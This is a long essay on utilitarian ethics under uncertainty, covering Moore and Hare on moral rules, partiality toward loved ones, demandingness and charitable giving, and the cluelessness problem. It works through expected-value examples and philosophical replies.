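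He thought that even a probable judgment about an act needs an assumption about its distant effects, because nobody can foresee effects beyond a few centuries at most. He suggested that an act's effects spread out over time into trifling changes, so the distant ones are unlikely to reverse the balance of the near ones. He did not claim to have proved this, and he admitted that without this assumption we would have no rational ground for calling any act even probably right.

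If we grant the assumption, experience can show that some kinds of act generally have better results than others. Moore thought it could support the rules against murder and theft, and those that require hard work, temperance and keeping promises. Almost everyone wants to live and to own things, so any society we know of needs such rules for its members to achieve anything worthwhile. This defence does not depend on what is good in itself, so someone who doubts that welfare is the only good has as much reason as a utilitarian to accept it.

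Moore then argued that a person can never be justified in thinking that her own case is an exception to such a rule. Breaking the rule is usually wrong, and her judgment that it is right this time is unlikely to be reliable enough to outweigh that. It is probably also biased, because she wants one of the results that breaking the rule would bring. Other people will follow her example without having her excuse, and she will find it easier to break the rule again. Moore wrote that there surely are cases in which someone should break the rule, but "we can never know which those cases are". He even thought it right to punish a man whose breach had done good, because letting him off would encourage others to break the rule without his excuse.

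When exceptions to a rule are rare, even someone who seems to have good judgment may usually be wrong when she thinks she has found one. Suppose a rule gives the best result in 95 cases out of 100, and a woman recognises 90% of the exceptions and mistakes only 10% of the ordinary cases for exceptions. In 100 cases she will find, on average, 4.5 real exceptions and 9.5 false ones, so she is right only about 32% of the time when she thinks she has found one. If she mistook just 1% of ordinary cases for exceptions, she would be right about 83% of the time. Whether she should always follow the rule therefore depends on how good her judgment is and how much she stands to gain or lose by trusting it, as well as on how rare exceptions are.

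Moore's advice covers only rules that are both generally useful and generally practised. He doubted that anyone could prove the usefulness of a rule that people do not already follow, and he saw a strong probability in favour of keeping to an existing custom, "even if it be a bad one". This is the least attractive part of his view, given how many past customs now appal us. Mill did not share it, and thought philosophers could already improve on many accepted rules. Where no established rule applies, Moore told people to judge directly by the value of the likely effects, weighted by their probability. He thought most choices were of this kind.

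### Hare's two levels

*Richard M. Hare* (Baron, 2023) describes Hare's division of moral thinking into two levels. At the intuitive level, people follow fairly simple principles they learned growing up, such as not stealing or breaking promises. At the critical level, they consider every relevant fact of the case, imagine themselves in the place of each person affected, and weigh those people's preferences as if they were their own. Hare argued that critical thinking, done properly, leads to utilitarian conclusions.

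Few people can do critical moral thinking properly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002) quotes Hare's description of an "archangel" with superhuman knowledge and "no human weaknesses", who could think critically about everything. Human beings are short of time and information and tend to favour themselves, so they usually do better thinking at the intuitive level.

Hare thought too many people would distort their beliefs about the facts to persuade themselves, like the lovers in *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, that their adultery served the greater good. They might have the right moral principle and still be wrong because they underestimated how much they would hurt someone. Similarly, whether to torture an informant depends, at the critical level, on how likely he is to reveal something nobody could learn another way, how many lives that would save, and what lasting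 harm the torture would do. But someone facing that decision in an emergency may do better to trust her feeling that torture is never justified.

If a person can move to Hare's critical level whenever a rule becomes inconvenient, the rule gives her little protection from her own bias, but if she cannot, she will sometimes follow it into a disaster she could have foreseen. How easily she should move depends on how good her judgment is, a question of fact that utilitarians have answered differently. Baron places Hare and Sidgwick on the conservative side because they put considerable trust in the rules a good upbringing teaches, while Bentham, Mill and Peter Singer argued against many of the rules of their own culture.

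### A promise

Suppose Nora has promised to help a colleague move house on Saturday. She is offered a day's work at a clinic, and she judges that breaking the promise would produce 10 more units of welfare than keeping it. Judgments like this are right 70% of the time. When they are wrong, breaking the promise produces 40 fewer units than keeping it, because the colleague was depending on her and will not trust her again. The expected value of breaking the promise is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 40 = −5, so Nora should keep it, although breaking it would probably do more good. Jill likewise chose the safe drug knowing that it was not the best one.

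The table shows how the expected value changes with the gain Nora foresees and with how often such judgments are right. The loss from being wrong stays at 40.

| Judgments right | Foresees a gain of 10 | Foresees a gain of 20 | Foresees a gain of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | −5 | 2 | 23 |
| 80% | 0 | 8 | 32 |
| 90% | 5 | 14 | 41 |

These figures depend on Nora knowing her record, and people seldom know theirs. If she keeps the promise, she never finds out how the day at the clinic would have gone, so she cannot easily count her successes. The record must also come from cases like this one. Her success rate in calm decisions about other people's promises will overstate how often she is right on a Saturday when she would rather not carry furniture. And the 10 must be what she gains if she is right. If she has already lowered it to allow for a mistake, she counts that chance twice.

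A naive utilitarian, the kind people often imagine, would break the promise because she expects 10 units from breaking it. She acts on her own estimates as if they were accurate. A prudent utilitarian accepts the same criterion of rightness and may make the same estimates, but she allows for how often estimates like hers are wrong.

Suppose each of them faces 100 such temptations. In 95 of them the foreseen gain is 10, and in the other five it is 200, perhaps because somebody is in danger. In those five, the expected value of breaking the promise is 0.7 × 200 − 0.3 × 40 = 128. The naive utilitarian breaks all 100 promises, for an expected total of 5 × 128 − 95 × 5 = 165. The prudent one breaks only those five, for an expected total of 640. Someone who follows Moore and never breaks a promise gets 0.

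On these figures, Mill's rule with limited exceptions does best and Moore's rule does worst. But Moore could say that people judge worst when they believe the stakes are enormous, and that nobody should assume they are right 70% of the time in such cases. If the loss from a mistake were still 40, keeping every promise would do better only if the utilitarian's success rate in the five large cases fell below one in six. If the loss were 500, breaking the promise would be worse even at a 70% success rate. Large schemes often carry large risks, so a prudent utilitarian should be more suspicious of an estimate when it recommends something drastic, especially if she would also benefit.

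### The nearest and dearest

Most people spend far more time and money on their families and friends than on strangers, and think they ought to, which seems to conflict directly with impartiality. *Decision-theoretic consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection* (Jackson, 1991) argues that an impartial person has good reason to live in much this way. We can better predict how our acts will affect people we know than how they will affect strangers, so we can often do the most good by concentrating on a small group.

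He compared this to policing the crowd at a football match. The officers could all roam, helping wherever they saw a need, or each could look after one section. The second plan may well work better, because each officer gets to know his section and no section goes unwatched. An officer who looks after his own section need not think that the people in it matter more than anyone else.

Earlier writers had used versions of this argument. According to Jeske's *Consequentialism and Partiality* (2020), both Mill and Sidgwick defended partial behaviour as a good rule of thumb for producing the most value. Moore thought that people should generally aim at goods affecting themselves and those they care about, because they are far more likely to secure those goods. He wrote that "Egoism is undoubtedly superior to Altruism as a doctrine of means".

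Suppose a woman can spend an evening helping a friend, with a 90% chance of doing him 1 unit of good, or helping a stranger, with a 30% chance of doing him 2 units. Helping the friend has an expected value of 0.9 and helping the stranger 0.6. She should help the friend, although she gives them equal weight and the stranger could gain twice as much. Helping the stranger would be better only if he could gain more than 3 units.

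Now suppose she could instead give the cost of the evening to a programme that has a 50% chance of doing 20 units of good for strangers. Its expected value is 10, about eleven times that of helping her friend. She still knows her friend better than she knows the strangers, but this no longer makes up for the difference in how much each could gain. Helping her friend would have the higher expected value only if the programme's chance of success fell below 4.5%.

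The second comparison is closer to the choice many people in rich countries face. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimated in 2021 that $4,500 given to the most effective public health charity would save one life on average. If each person saved lives another fifty years, $100 buys about thirteen months of life in expectation. Even if the estimate is ten times too optimistic, $100 buys about forty days, which is probably worth more than a good dinner for a friend.

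An evaluator also weakens Jackson's premise, because a donor doesn't need to know the strangers if other people have studied whether the programme works. Critics can still doubt the information. In *Local Action and Remote Donation*, a dialogue on Jeff Kaufman's website, one speaker asks how a donor can know that money sent abroad does any good, and thinks that people who know a community should look after it. The other replies that rich people mostly live near other rich people, so if everyone helps their own community, richer people get most of the help. Jackson's officers don't have this problem because their chief can send more of them to the sections that need them most, whereas no one assigns friends and relatives according to need.

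### One thought too many

Bernard Williams objected that this kind of defence gives the wrong reason for helping the people we love. He imagined a man who can save only one of several people in danger, one of whom is his wife. Williams wrote that if the man thinks both that she is his wife and that it is permissible to save one's wife in such situations, he has "one thought too many". A man who saves his wife because he can predict her welfare more accurately than the others' seems to make a worse mistake.

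In 1793 William Godwin imagined a fire from which a rescuer could save either Archbishop Fénelon, whose writings would benefit thousands, or a chambermaid. He thought the rescuer should save the archbishop, even if the chambermaid was the rescuer's wife or mother, and asked "What magic is there" in the word "my". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that, for Williams, even considering such a sacrifice is a moral mistake.

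Utilitarians reply that their principle is about which acts are right, not what people should be thinking. Mill guessed that 99 percent of what people do comes from motives other than duty, and he saw nothing wrong with that as long as no duty forbids the act. Peter Railton argued in 1984 that a sophisticated consequentialist would develop habits and attachments that rarely involve thinking about overall consequences. Jackson held that a person should want good outcomes, such as his wife's survival. As Heydari Fard explains, he thought that also wanting to maximise expected value would be "double counting". The man can therefore jump in to save his wife with only the thought Williams allows him.

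This answers the complaint about the man's thoughts, but he can still ask what makes it right to save her. On the utilitarian account, her welfare counts in full for her own sake, and her being his wife matters only through its effects. Diane Jeske disagrees. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of her book *Rationality and Moral Theory*, she thinks friendship and love give people reasons that do not derive from any other kind, and that we know this by direct intuition. If she is right, the utilitarian reaches the right act but leaves out part of what makes it right. Utilitarians have to deny that such reasons exist, so the more they trust the intuition, the less confident they should be in their principle.

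Godwin's fire is a harder case, because the utilitarian may have to say that the husband acts wrongly by saving his wife, though she can add that he has the right character. James Griffin observed that partiality becomes part of a person, who cannot take it up and drop it at will. A man who could abandon his wife to save an archbishop would probably have loved her less in the years before the fire, and many such marriages would lose more welfare than rescuing a few archbishops could restore. So the best character for him may lead him to save the wrong person in the fire. This position is consistent, but many people will find it hard to believe that he did anything wrong.

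### When the facts stop helping

A defence of partiality that depends on what people know fails when they know more. Michael Smith's chapter *Consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection* (2009) describes a man called Bloggs who can give $100 to either his child or a stranger. Bloggs correctly believes that the stranger would benefit slightly more, and believes that the consequences are otherwise the same. He gives the money to his child, as most of us would. Jackson's argument does not justify this choice, because nothing is uncertain, and universal utilitarianism implies that Bloggs acts wrongly.

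Jeske and Fumerton argue in *Relatives and Relativism* that one can always invent such cases, because one person's actions can affect whether others can meet their own special obligations. Suppose a mother can either look after her sick child or leave him and enable two other parents to look after theirs. If it is valuable for parents to care for their children, it is better for two parents to do so than one. A consequentialist who values this care equally, whoever the parent is, must tell the mother to leave, which seems wrong to most people.

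Some utilitarians accept that their advice depends on the facts and see no fault in that. A rule that parents should look after their own children is good because small children need steady care from people who love them. If children did equally well with any adult, it would be odd to insist on the rule. These facts are unlikely to change soon, so a justification that depends on them can still be secure in practice. Hare's followers can add that our feelings about Bloggs come from growing up in a world where presents to one's children have many other effects, such as making them feel loved. The case rules out those effects, but our feelings may not adjust.

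That reply is plausible in Bloggs's case, because so little is at stake and his choice is so unlike real ones. It is less convincing in the mother's case, since people can easily imagine her situation and still think she should stay.

A blog post at Crooked Timber (2003) suggests a different foundation for partiality. It suggests that if we did not know who we would be, we would prefer to live in a world where parents pay special attention to their children over one where everyone is a "Benthamite maximiser". It follows that such attention is permissible, perhaps even obligatory, without what the post calls Jackson's "bold claims". This makes partiality more secure, because Bloggs's act is now right even when the stranger would gain more. But the argument judges acts by the kind of world they belong to, so it is no longer universal utilitarianism. Someone who finds it convincing has a reason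 to be less confident in the principle.

### How much the principle demands

Donors are rather like Bloggs, except that the stranger would gain far more. Critics call universal utilitarianism too demanding because it seems to require people to give away money and time as long as someone else would gain more than the giver loses. Singer argued in 1972 that people in rich countries can prevent deaths from hunger and easily preventable disease by giving away some of their income. If he is right, they are choosing whether to save someone almost every time they buy something.

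Mill thought the principle asked for much less. He wrote that all but one person in a thousand rarely have a chance to benefit people on a large scale, and that the rest of the time they need attend only to the interests of a few people. That may have been a fair description of Britain in his day, but it depends on what people are able to do. Anyone with a bank account and some spare income can now help distant strangers, so Mill's reason for letting most people attend only to those around them no longer applies to anyone with those means.

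Uncertainty reduces what the principle demands, though by less than one might hope. Suppose a woman earns $60,000 a year and GiveWell's figure of $4,500 per life saved holds throughout her career. If she gives half her income, she may be miserable and stop after three years, having given $90,000, enough to save 20 lives. If she gives 10% for thirty years, she gives $180,000 and saves 40. Since she cannot be sure how much she can bear to give, she has a good utilitarian reason to start modestly. But she would save 80 if she could keep up 20%, and most people give much less than 10%.

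The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two other replies. Some consequentialists accept that morality is extremely demanding. They then have to explain how it can require what normal people cannot bring themselves to do, because, as Griffin argued, morality can require only what people can be motivated to do. This objection seems weak against giving 20%, which some people manage, and stronger against giving nearly everything. Others, such as David Brink, say that morality is only one source of reasons, and that a person may sometimes have better reason to do something else. This makes the demand easier to live with, because she may reasonably decline it, but most defenders of consequentialism did not mean their theory to be so easy to set aside.

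In a further reply on his blog, Philosophy, et cetera (2014), Chappell takes utilitarianism to be an account of what a person has most reason to do, and treats how much she must do to be minimally decent as a separate question. Someone who gives 10% when she could give 20% is then not a moral monster, though she had more reason to give 20%. This makes utilitarianism seem much less harsh, but utilitarians still need a separate account of decency. Chappell adds that the case for favouring loved ones supports, at most, a version of consequentialism that gives them extra weight, and he doubts that this would make a huge difference in practice. The earlier figures support him. If the woman counted her friend's welfare five times, helping him would be worth 4.5, which is still less than half the value of the aid. Someone may want to give friends that extra weight because she doubts impartiality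 itself, but uncertainty about effects is not a reason to do so.

Smith reads the nearest and dearest objection as a worry about what would happen if many people tried to maximise impartial value. They might give up the projects and relationships that make their lives worth living, and leave everyone worse off. A utilitarian can agree that it would be a mistake to teach everyone to live like that. But this does not excuse one person who is deciding whether to give another $4,500 this year, because her decision will not make millions of others do the same. As long as most people give little, the money will do far more good elsewhere than it does for her, and her limited stamina is a reason to keep only what she sincerely believes she could not give without exhausting herself.

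## When the effects are too uncertain to weigh

The advice to follow good rules and give to well-studied charities assumes that an act's distant effects rarely outweigh its near ones. Moore made this assumption openly but could not prove it. Smart was more confident, writing that remote consequences "rapidly approximate to zero like the furthermost ripples on a pond". If Smart was right, a utilitarian can estimate the effects she can foresee and ignore the rest. Otherwise, she may be unable to say which of two acts has the better consequences overall, even in expectation, a predicament philosophers call cluelessness.

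### The bandit and the old lady

In 2000, James Lenman attacked Smart's assumption with a story that Shiller quotes in *Chance and the dissipation of our acts' effects*. Around 100 BC, a bandit called Richard raids a village in what is now southern Germany and kills everyone except a pregnant woman, Angie, whom he spares on a whim. Angie turns out to be an ancestor of Adolf Hitler, who would never have existed if Richard had killed her. Judged by actual results, sparing her may have been worse than killing the others.

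It is less of a coincidence than it looks that Angie was an ancestor of Hitler. A hundred generations back, a family tree has 2^100 places, or about 10^30. Far fewer people were alive then, so the same people must each fill a great many places. Most people of Angie's time who had any descendants in the twentieth century probably had Hitler among them.

Much smaller acts also change who will exist. In *Cluelessness*, Greaves imagines helping an old lady across the road. Both people then arrive everywhere slightly later that day and delay others by a few seconds. Some of them conceive a child that day, and a delay of seconds almost certainly means that a different sperm fertilises the egg. The resulting child lives a different life from the one who would have existed, and changes who else is conceived. If each change led to two more in the next generation, there would be over a billion after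 thirty generations. Some of the people whose existence depends on the act will be tyrants, and others will stop tyrants.

Chappell (2023), in *The Cluelessness Objection*, reconstructs Lenman's argument from such cases in three premises:

1. We have no idea what the long-term effects of our acts will be.
2. If consequentialism is true, those effects determine what we ought to do.
3. An adequate moral theory must be able to guide action, so it cannot rest on reasons that nobody can know.

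If all three are true, consequentialism is not an adequate theory, and neither is universal utilitarianism, which is one form of it.

Shiller disputes the first premise. If some events are matters of real chance, an act changes the probabilities of many possible futures rather than leading to one definite future, and these changes may fade. If someone puts the three of diamonds on top of a deck and then shuffles it thoroughly, that card is no more likely than any other to end up on top. Two thousand years of chance events may likewise have removed any effect that sparing Angie had on the probability of a dictator like Hitler, even though sparing her made Hitler himself possible.

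This rescues Smart only if the shuffling is very thorough. Suppose Richard's mercy saved one life and raised the probability of a later massacre of ten million people by one in a million. The expected loss from the massacre is ten lives, which outweighs the one he saved. The increase would have to be smaller than one in ten million for the mercy to do more good than harm in expectation. Shiller argues that such changes are typically tiny, but the argument depends on chance events being common, and Shiller grants that it is unclear whether there are any.

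Greaves argues that another hope, that the distant effects will cancel out despite being large, is almost certainly mistaken. Suppose an act has 10,000 distant effects, and each independently adds or subtracts one unit of welfare with equal probability. On average the total will be about 80 units away from zero, or about 800 with a million effects. If the act with 10,000 distant effects also does one unit of foreseeable good, it has only about a 50.4% chance of turning out better than the alternative.

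### Ignorance that cancels

Unless Shiller is right, then, we can hardly ever know which act will have the best results. Jill did not know which drug was best for her patient either, but she still knew what to prescribe. Greaves argues that the same reasoning applies to helping the old lady. For every story in which helping her leads to a murderous dictator in the twenty-second century, there is an equally plausible story in which not helping her does. These possibilities add the same amount to the expected value of each act, so the acts differ in expected value only by the good that helping does her. Greaves calls this kind of ignorance simple cluelessness and thinks it is not a threat to anyone.

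Lenman anticipated this reply and objected that it relies on a principle of indifference, which tells us to treat possibilities as equally likely when we have no more reason to expect one than another. This principle can give contradictory probabilities. Suppose all we know is that someone will take a book from a shelf and that its cover has a single colour. The probability that the cover is red is one half if we treat red and not red as equally likely, but one tenth if we treat ten colours, including red, as equally likely.

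Greaves answers that this refutes the principle only in its most general form. Statisticians who analyse medical trials usually start from a neutral assumption of this kind, so anyone who trusts their results must accept some such reasoning. In *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference* (2004), Elinor Mason concedes that we cannot defend the principle independently, but argues that abandoning it would mean abandoning practical rationality in general, which would hurt every moral theory. This seems enough to justify using the principle in the old lady's case, because the stories for and against helping her mirror each other.

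Lenman also thought that a consequentialist's reason to save a life could only be a drop in the ocean beside such vast unknown stakes. Chappell replies that the size of the unknown stakes doesn't weaken the reason, because a life is worth as much when the fate of billions is unknown as when nothing else is at stake. Chappell is right about the strength of the reason, provided the unknown effects do not favour either side.

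A harder objection is that someone who cares about actual results needs a reason to care about expected ones. If she recommends maximizing expected value as a method because it leads to the best results, she is claiming to know something about distant results after all. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* (2009) suggest that she could make expected value the criterion of rightness instead of just a method. Some utilitarians do this, as in the case of Alice and the bus ticket, but it departs from the principle's strict definition.

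Another way out, considered in the notes, is to count only what an act causes in the everyday sense, which excludes whatever results from another person's free choice. Hitler's crimes would then not be consequences of Richard's mercy. But a donor seems to have the same reason to feed famine victims whether a drought or a corrupt government caused the famine, and a utilitarian who ignored harms that result from other people's choices would ignore much of what makes lives go badly.

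### Evidence that conflicts

Greaves thinks cluelessness is a real problem when the reasons on the two sides are not symmetrical. In what she calls complex cluelessness, we have some reasons to think that one act will tend to have much better distant effects than another, other reasons to think the opposite, and no clear way to weigh them.

Her example is the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that distributes insecticide-treated bed nets. Evaluators rank it highly because it prevents children's deaths, but preventing these deaths also affects population size. Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, finds that studies disagree even about the direction of the effect. When fewer children die, parents tend to have fewer. Many studies find that this offsets the lives saved, while others find that the fall in births is smaller. It is also unclear whether a larger population would be good.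 It strains the natural world but may produce more inventions, and many philosophers think that extra happy lives are good in themselves. Nets from foreign donors may also lead citizens to demand less from their own health services.

A donation's effect on the risk of human extinction could matter much more than the number of children it saves. Mogensen cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that cutting this risk by one millionth of one percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. On that estimate, a donation that saves one life does more harm than good if it raises the probability of extinction by more than 1 in 10 quadrillion. Nobody can measure a change that small or say whether bed nets raise or lower the risk.

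Treating such acts as exactly equal in expectation doesn't help, because any small advantage would then settle the choice. Suppose a donor is torn between the malaria charity and the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which arranges treats for critically ill children, because she cannot weigh their distant effects. If she then learns that her bank will add a dollar to any gift to the malaria charity, she will probably be as torn as before. She cannot compare the two gifts, which is different from thinking them equal, and philosophers call such acts incomparable.

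*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that Greaves's distinction between the two kinds of cluelessness fails, and that the problem is worse than she believes. This argument has some force, since even helping old ladies across roads may have systematic effects. For instance, it keeps some of them alive longer, which affects pensions, hospitals and elections. But it is hard to believe that these effects matter as much as the size of the world's population, so the distinction may be one of degree.

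Greaves herself doubts how deep the problem goes. Choosing a career, having children and giving up caffeine also involve good arguments on both sides and no agreed way to weigh them, yet most people make these choices without feeling paralysed. She suspects that either donors who feel paralysed are overreacting, or she has not yet found the true source of their discomfort.

### A set of probabilities

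A person with conflicting evidence might refuse to settle on a single probability. Her confidence is then a set of probabilities, which philosophers call an imprecise credence. If she thinks the evidence allows any probability from 0.3 to 0.8 that a dam will fail, she uses all of them and does not treat the midpoint, 0.55, as her real opinion.

She also needs a rule for choosing. On the maximality rule, an act is permissible unless some alternative has a higher expected value on every probability in the set. Mogensen thinks nobody has found a clearly better rule, though he does not claim that this one is certainly correct. One of its faults is that it can let someone turn down a sure gain. Suppose a woman's credence that it will rain covers everything from 0.1 to 0.8. She can take one bet that pays $15 if it stays dry and costs her $10 if it rains, and another that pays $15 if it rains and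 costs her $10 if it stays dry. If she takes both, she is certain to gain $5. But neither bet has a positive expected value on every probability in the set, so the rule lets her refuse the first and then the second.

A stricter rule would have her judge each act by the least favourable probability in the set. Mogensen thinks this pessimism may be rational but surely isn't compulsory. The rule can also require people to pay to avoid free information.

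In *Bracketing Cluelessness*, Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025) put invented numbers on Mogensen's comparison of the two charities. A gift to the malaria charity gives one child 10 units of welfare, and a gift to the wish-granting charity gives another child 1 unit. The welfare of future people is −100 if the world's resources run out and 50 if they do not. The probability that resources run out is 0.3 if the donor gives to the wish-granting charity, but it could be anything from 0.3 to 0.8 if she gives to the malaria charity, because a larger population might use more resources.

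| Gift | Probability that resources run out | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Wish-granting charity | 0.3 | 1 − 30 + 35 = 6 |
| Malaria charity | 0.3 | 10 − 30 + 35 = 15 |
| Malaria charity | 0.8 | 10 − 80 + 10 = −60 |

The malaria charity has the higher expected value if the probability is below 0.36 and the lower one if it is above. Since the set contains probabilities on both sides, the maximality rule permits either gift, even though the malaria charity does ten times as much foreseeable good. The malaria charity would have to do more than 76 units of immediate good, instead of 10, to have the higher expected value on every probability in the set.

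The numbers matter less than whether a real donor's uncertainty is wide enough to have this effect. Mogensen admits that he cannot prove it is, and relies on it seeming clear to most people. Kollin and colleagues add that we are unaware of many of the ways the future could turn out. Nobody who gave money to physics in 1890 could have listed nuclear weapons among the possible results. We can set aside some probability for outcomes that nobody has thought of, but we have no principled way to say how much, or whether those outcomes would be good or bad on balance. We also cannot assume that they cancel out, because each one discovered so far, such as climate change, has favoured some acts over others.

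### When nearly everything is permissible

Uncertainty about nearby effects softened utilitarianism by giving people reasons to keep promises, look after their friends and start giving modestly, but uncertainty about distant effects could leave it providing almost no guidance. If every large gift might affect the population, economic growth or the risk of extinction, the maximality rule would permit a person to give half her income, a tenth or nothing. Chappell imagines a For Malaria Foundation and worries that defenders of imprecise credences may have to say we have as much reason to support it as the Against Malaria Foundation.

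The rule implies that the two charities are incomparable, not that the reasons for supporting them are equally strong. But a utilitarian who follows the rule still cannot say that it would be wrong to support the charity that spreads malaria.

The rule does forbid some acts. If two acts differ only in their near effects, or if their distant effects are symmetric, the one with better near effects comes out ahead under every probability assignment. A donor who can send the same nets to the same village through an honest agent or a thief must choose the honest agent, unless theft also has distant effects she cannot weigh. But in the choices that matter most to utilitarians, such as which large problem to work on, the distant effects differ systematically.

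Utilitarians who focus mainly on the future face this problem too. Some hope to influence events that would settle the long-term future, such as human extinction, since we may know that it would be bad even if we know little else. Kollin and colleagues reply that knowing the value of such an event does not tell us which acts make it more likely. Cutting stocks of nuclear weapons could weaken deterrence and lead to a first strike, and research on new germs to prevent pandemics could help people make biological weapons.

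### Leaving out what one cannot weigh

Most people would say the donor should ignore the effects she cannot weigh and save the child. Kollin and colleagues develop two versions of this idea, which they call bracketing.

The bottom-up version considers beneficiaries one at a time. It leaves out anyone for whom it is unclear which act is better and adds up the welfare of the rest. The donor leaves out future people, compares 10 with 1 and gives to the malaria charity. The trouble is that effects which are unclear for each person can be clear for a group. Suppose nobody has any idea how likely a dam is to fail, and someone must choose between two acts that give Ben, Carla and Dan these amounts of welfare:

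| Act | If the dam holds | If the dam fails |
|---|---|---|
| First | Ben 1, Carla 10, Dan 0 | Ben 1, Carla 0, Dan 10 |
| Second | Ben 0, Carla 0, Dan 20 | Ben 0, Carla 20, Dan 0 |

It is unclear which act is better for Carla and which is better for Dan. The bottom-up version therefore counts only the effect on Ben and recommends the first act. Yet the second act produces 20 units whatever happens, and the first produces 11. The recommendation also depends on how we group the beneficiaries. If we treated Carla and Dan as one household, the second act would clearly be better for that household, and the recommendation would change.

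The top-down version avoids this by using the largest groups for whom one act is clearly better or the two are clearly equal. In the dam case, the largest such group is all three people, so the second act ranks higher. In the charity case, it is the two children, so the malaria charity ranks higher. Kollin and colleagues therefore prefer this version.

Both versions can rank acts in a circle. Take three acts that affect only Ben and Carla, with the same dam:

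| Act | If the dam holds | If the dam fails |
|---|---|---|
| A | Ben 2, Carla 2 | Ben 2, Carla 10 |
| B | Ben 1, Carla 20 | Ben 1, Carla 2 |
| C | Ben 0, Carla 10 | Ben 0, Carla 20 |

Between A and B, it is unclear which is better for Carla or for the two together, so only the effect on Ben counts, and A wins. B wins against C for the same reason. C wins against A because it is clearly better for the two together, giving Carla 8 or 10 units more and Ben only 2 fewer. A therefore beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

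Someone who ranks acts like this may be open to exploitation. If she follows the ranking step by step through a series of trades, she can end up accepting a slightly worse version of A when she could have kept A. Kollin and colleagues avoid this by having her compare whole plans. She first discards every plan that ordinary consequentialist reasoning rules out, and brackets only when choosing among the rest. They are not confident that this is the best solution, since it may not require people to gather information when they obviously should.

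Kollin and colleagues present bracketing as an alternative to orthodox consequentialism, and it generally favours helping people now over trying to shape the distant future. A universal utilitarian who keeps her principle could adopt bracketing only as a decision procedure. She would then want to know whether people who bracket do more good in the long run than people who don't, but she is clueless about that. If she adopts it without knowing, she is relying on common sense rather than her principle to decide which effects should guide her, though that may be reasonable.

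Chappell's own reply reaches much the same result more simply. He thinks that effects nobody can know cannot guide anyone, so we should go by the known benefit of saving a child until a sceptic shows what the right estimate would be instead. This works well against a sceptic who only points out that the future is unknown. It works less well here, as Chappell partly concedes, because the donor knows that saving lives may change the population but not whether that is good.

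### One best guess

Another response is to insist on a single probability. A donor has to give her money to somebody, and whatever she does, she is in effect betting on one view of the future. According to this response, she should think as hard as she can, make her best guess and maximise expected value, and she can change the guess if new evidence arrives.

Gregory Lewis, who has written on this question for effective altruists, points to the record of political forecasters. Good forecasters give precise probabilities for events such as wars and election results, and these probabilities do better than chance. Someone who refused to give a probability would throw away the information behind it. Lewis thinks that people who use similar reasoning to decide which acts do more good can also expect their guesses to be better than nothing.

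Anthony DiGiovanni, one of Kollin's co-authors, answers that a person who gives a range is not guessing at random, so evidence that good forecasters beat random guesses does not show that they beat people who give ranges. The forecasters' record may also not carry over to long-run effects, because they learn within a few years whether they were right, and nobody has scored a forecast of what bed nets will do to the world over a thousand years. Having to choose does not settle the matter either, since picking one of two incomparable careers does not show that a person thought it better.

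His main complaint, which the charity example illustrates, is that a precise guess is arbitrary. If the donor's best guess is a 0.35 probability that resources will run out after a gift to the malaria charity, that gift has an expected value of 7.5, and she should choose it over the other charity, whose expected value is 6. If her best guess is 0.37, the gift's expected value is only 4.5, and she should choose the other charity. Hardly anyone could explain why the evidence supports one of these probabilities more than the other, yet her choice depends on it.

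Defenders of a single guess can make the same objection to the set. If its lower end were 0.37 instead of 0.3, the wish-granting charity would win on every probability, and the maximality rule would require the donor to choose it. If the upper end were 0.35 instead of 0.8, she would have to choose the malaria charity. DiGiovanni accepts that the ends of a set are also somewhat arbitrary, but thinks a range still misrepresents our ignorance less than a point does. He seems right that a range is a more honest report of what someone believes. It is less clear that a range is a better basis for a decision, because a small change at one end can take the donor from being free to choose either charity to being required to choose one.

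### Degrees of support

The maximality rule also ignores how strongly the set favours an act. Suppose an act is much better than its alternative on 999 of the set's thousand probabilities and slightly worse on the other. The rule permits both acts, as it would if the thousand were evenly split. Some critics therefore want a measure of how well the evidence supports each act, with no sharp line between clear and unclear cases.

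One simple method compares the midpoints of the expected values. The malaria charity's expected values range from −60 to 15, with a midpoint of −22.5, so the wish-granting charity ranks higher at 6. This gives the donor an answer, though not the one most people expected, and the method has odd implications in other cases.

Suppose a set contains three ways of assigning probabilities. One act has expected values of 2, 0 and 0 under them, and another has 0, 1 and 0. The midpoints of their ranges are 1 and 0.5, so the first act ranks higher. Then suppose we learn about something else that will happen whichever act we choose, with expected values of 0, 5 and 0. The totals become 2, 5 and 0 for the first act and 0, 6 and 0 for the second. The midpoints become 2.5 and 3, so the second act ranks higher, although the difference between the acts is the same as before under each way of assigning probabilities.

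Defenders of such measures can reply that every rule for imprecise credences has some odd implication, and that this one is easier to accept than having no guidance at all. They also have to explain why the middle of the set deserves special attention. If the evidence favors no probability in the set over any other, the middle is no better supported than the ends. If the middle is better supported, the set did not fully describe what the person believed. The second possibility seems more natural for most people, who find some probabilities in a range more plausible than others, but nobody has yet worked it into a rule that most philosophers accept.

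### Whether a true theory must be usable

Someone could accept that we are clueless but deny that this counts against utilitarianism. Chappell rejects Lenman's third premise, that an adequate theory must give guidance. He imagines a person who has to pull a magic lever to the left or the right and knows only that the fate of the world depends on it. Morality gives her no guidance on which way to pull, but it would be strange to conclude that the fate of the world doesn't matter. He thinks she should blame her circumstances, not the theory.

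Dorsey (2012), in *Consequentialism, metaphysical realism and the argument from cluelessness*, compares Lenman's argument with scepticism about the external world. Even if a sceptic shows that we cannot know what the world is like, few people conclude that there is no world independent of our minds. Dorsey thinks cluelessness should trouble consequentialists no more than scepticism troubles people who believe in such a world.

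These replies defeat Chappell's version of the argument, since nothing guarantees that moral truths are convenient. They are less effective against the version in the MIT OpenCourseWare notes. Starting the Holocaust changed, on an enormous scale, which people would exist. If actual consequences determine what is right, it is almost impossible to know whether Hitler acted wrongly. But we do know that he acted wrongly, so consequentialism is false. This version requires only that a theory not imply that we are ignorant of something we plainly know, whether or not the theory is useful. Anyone who is sure that the principle implies that we don't know Hitler acted wrongly can be no more confident in the principle than in that implication.

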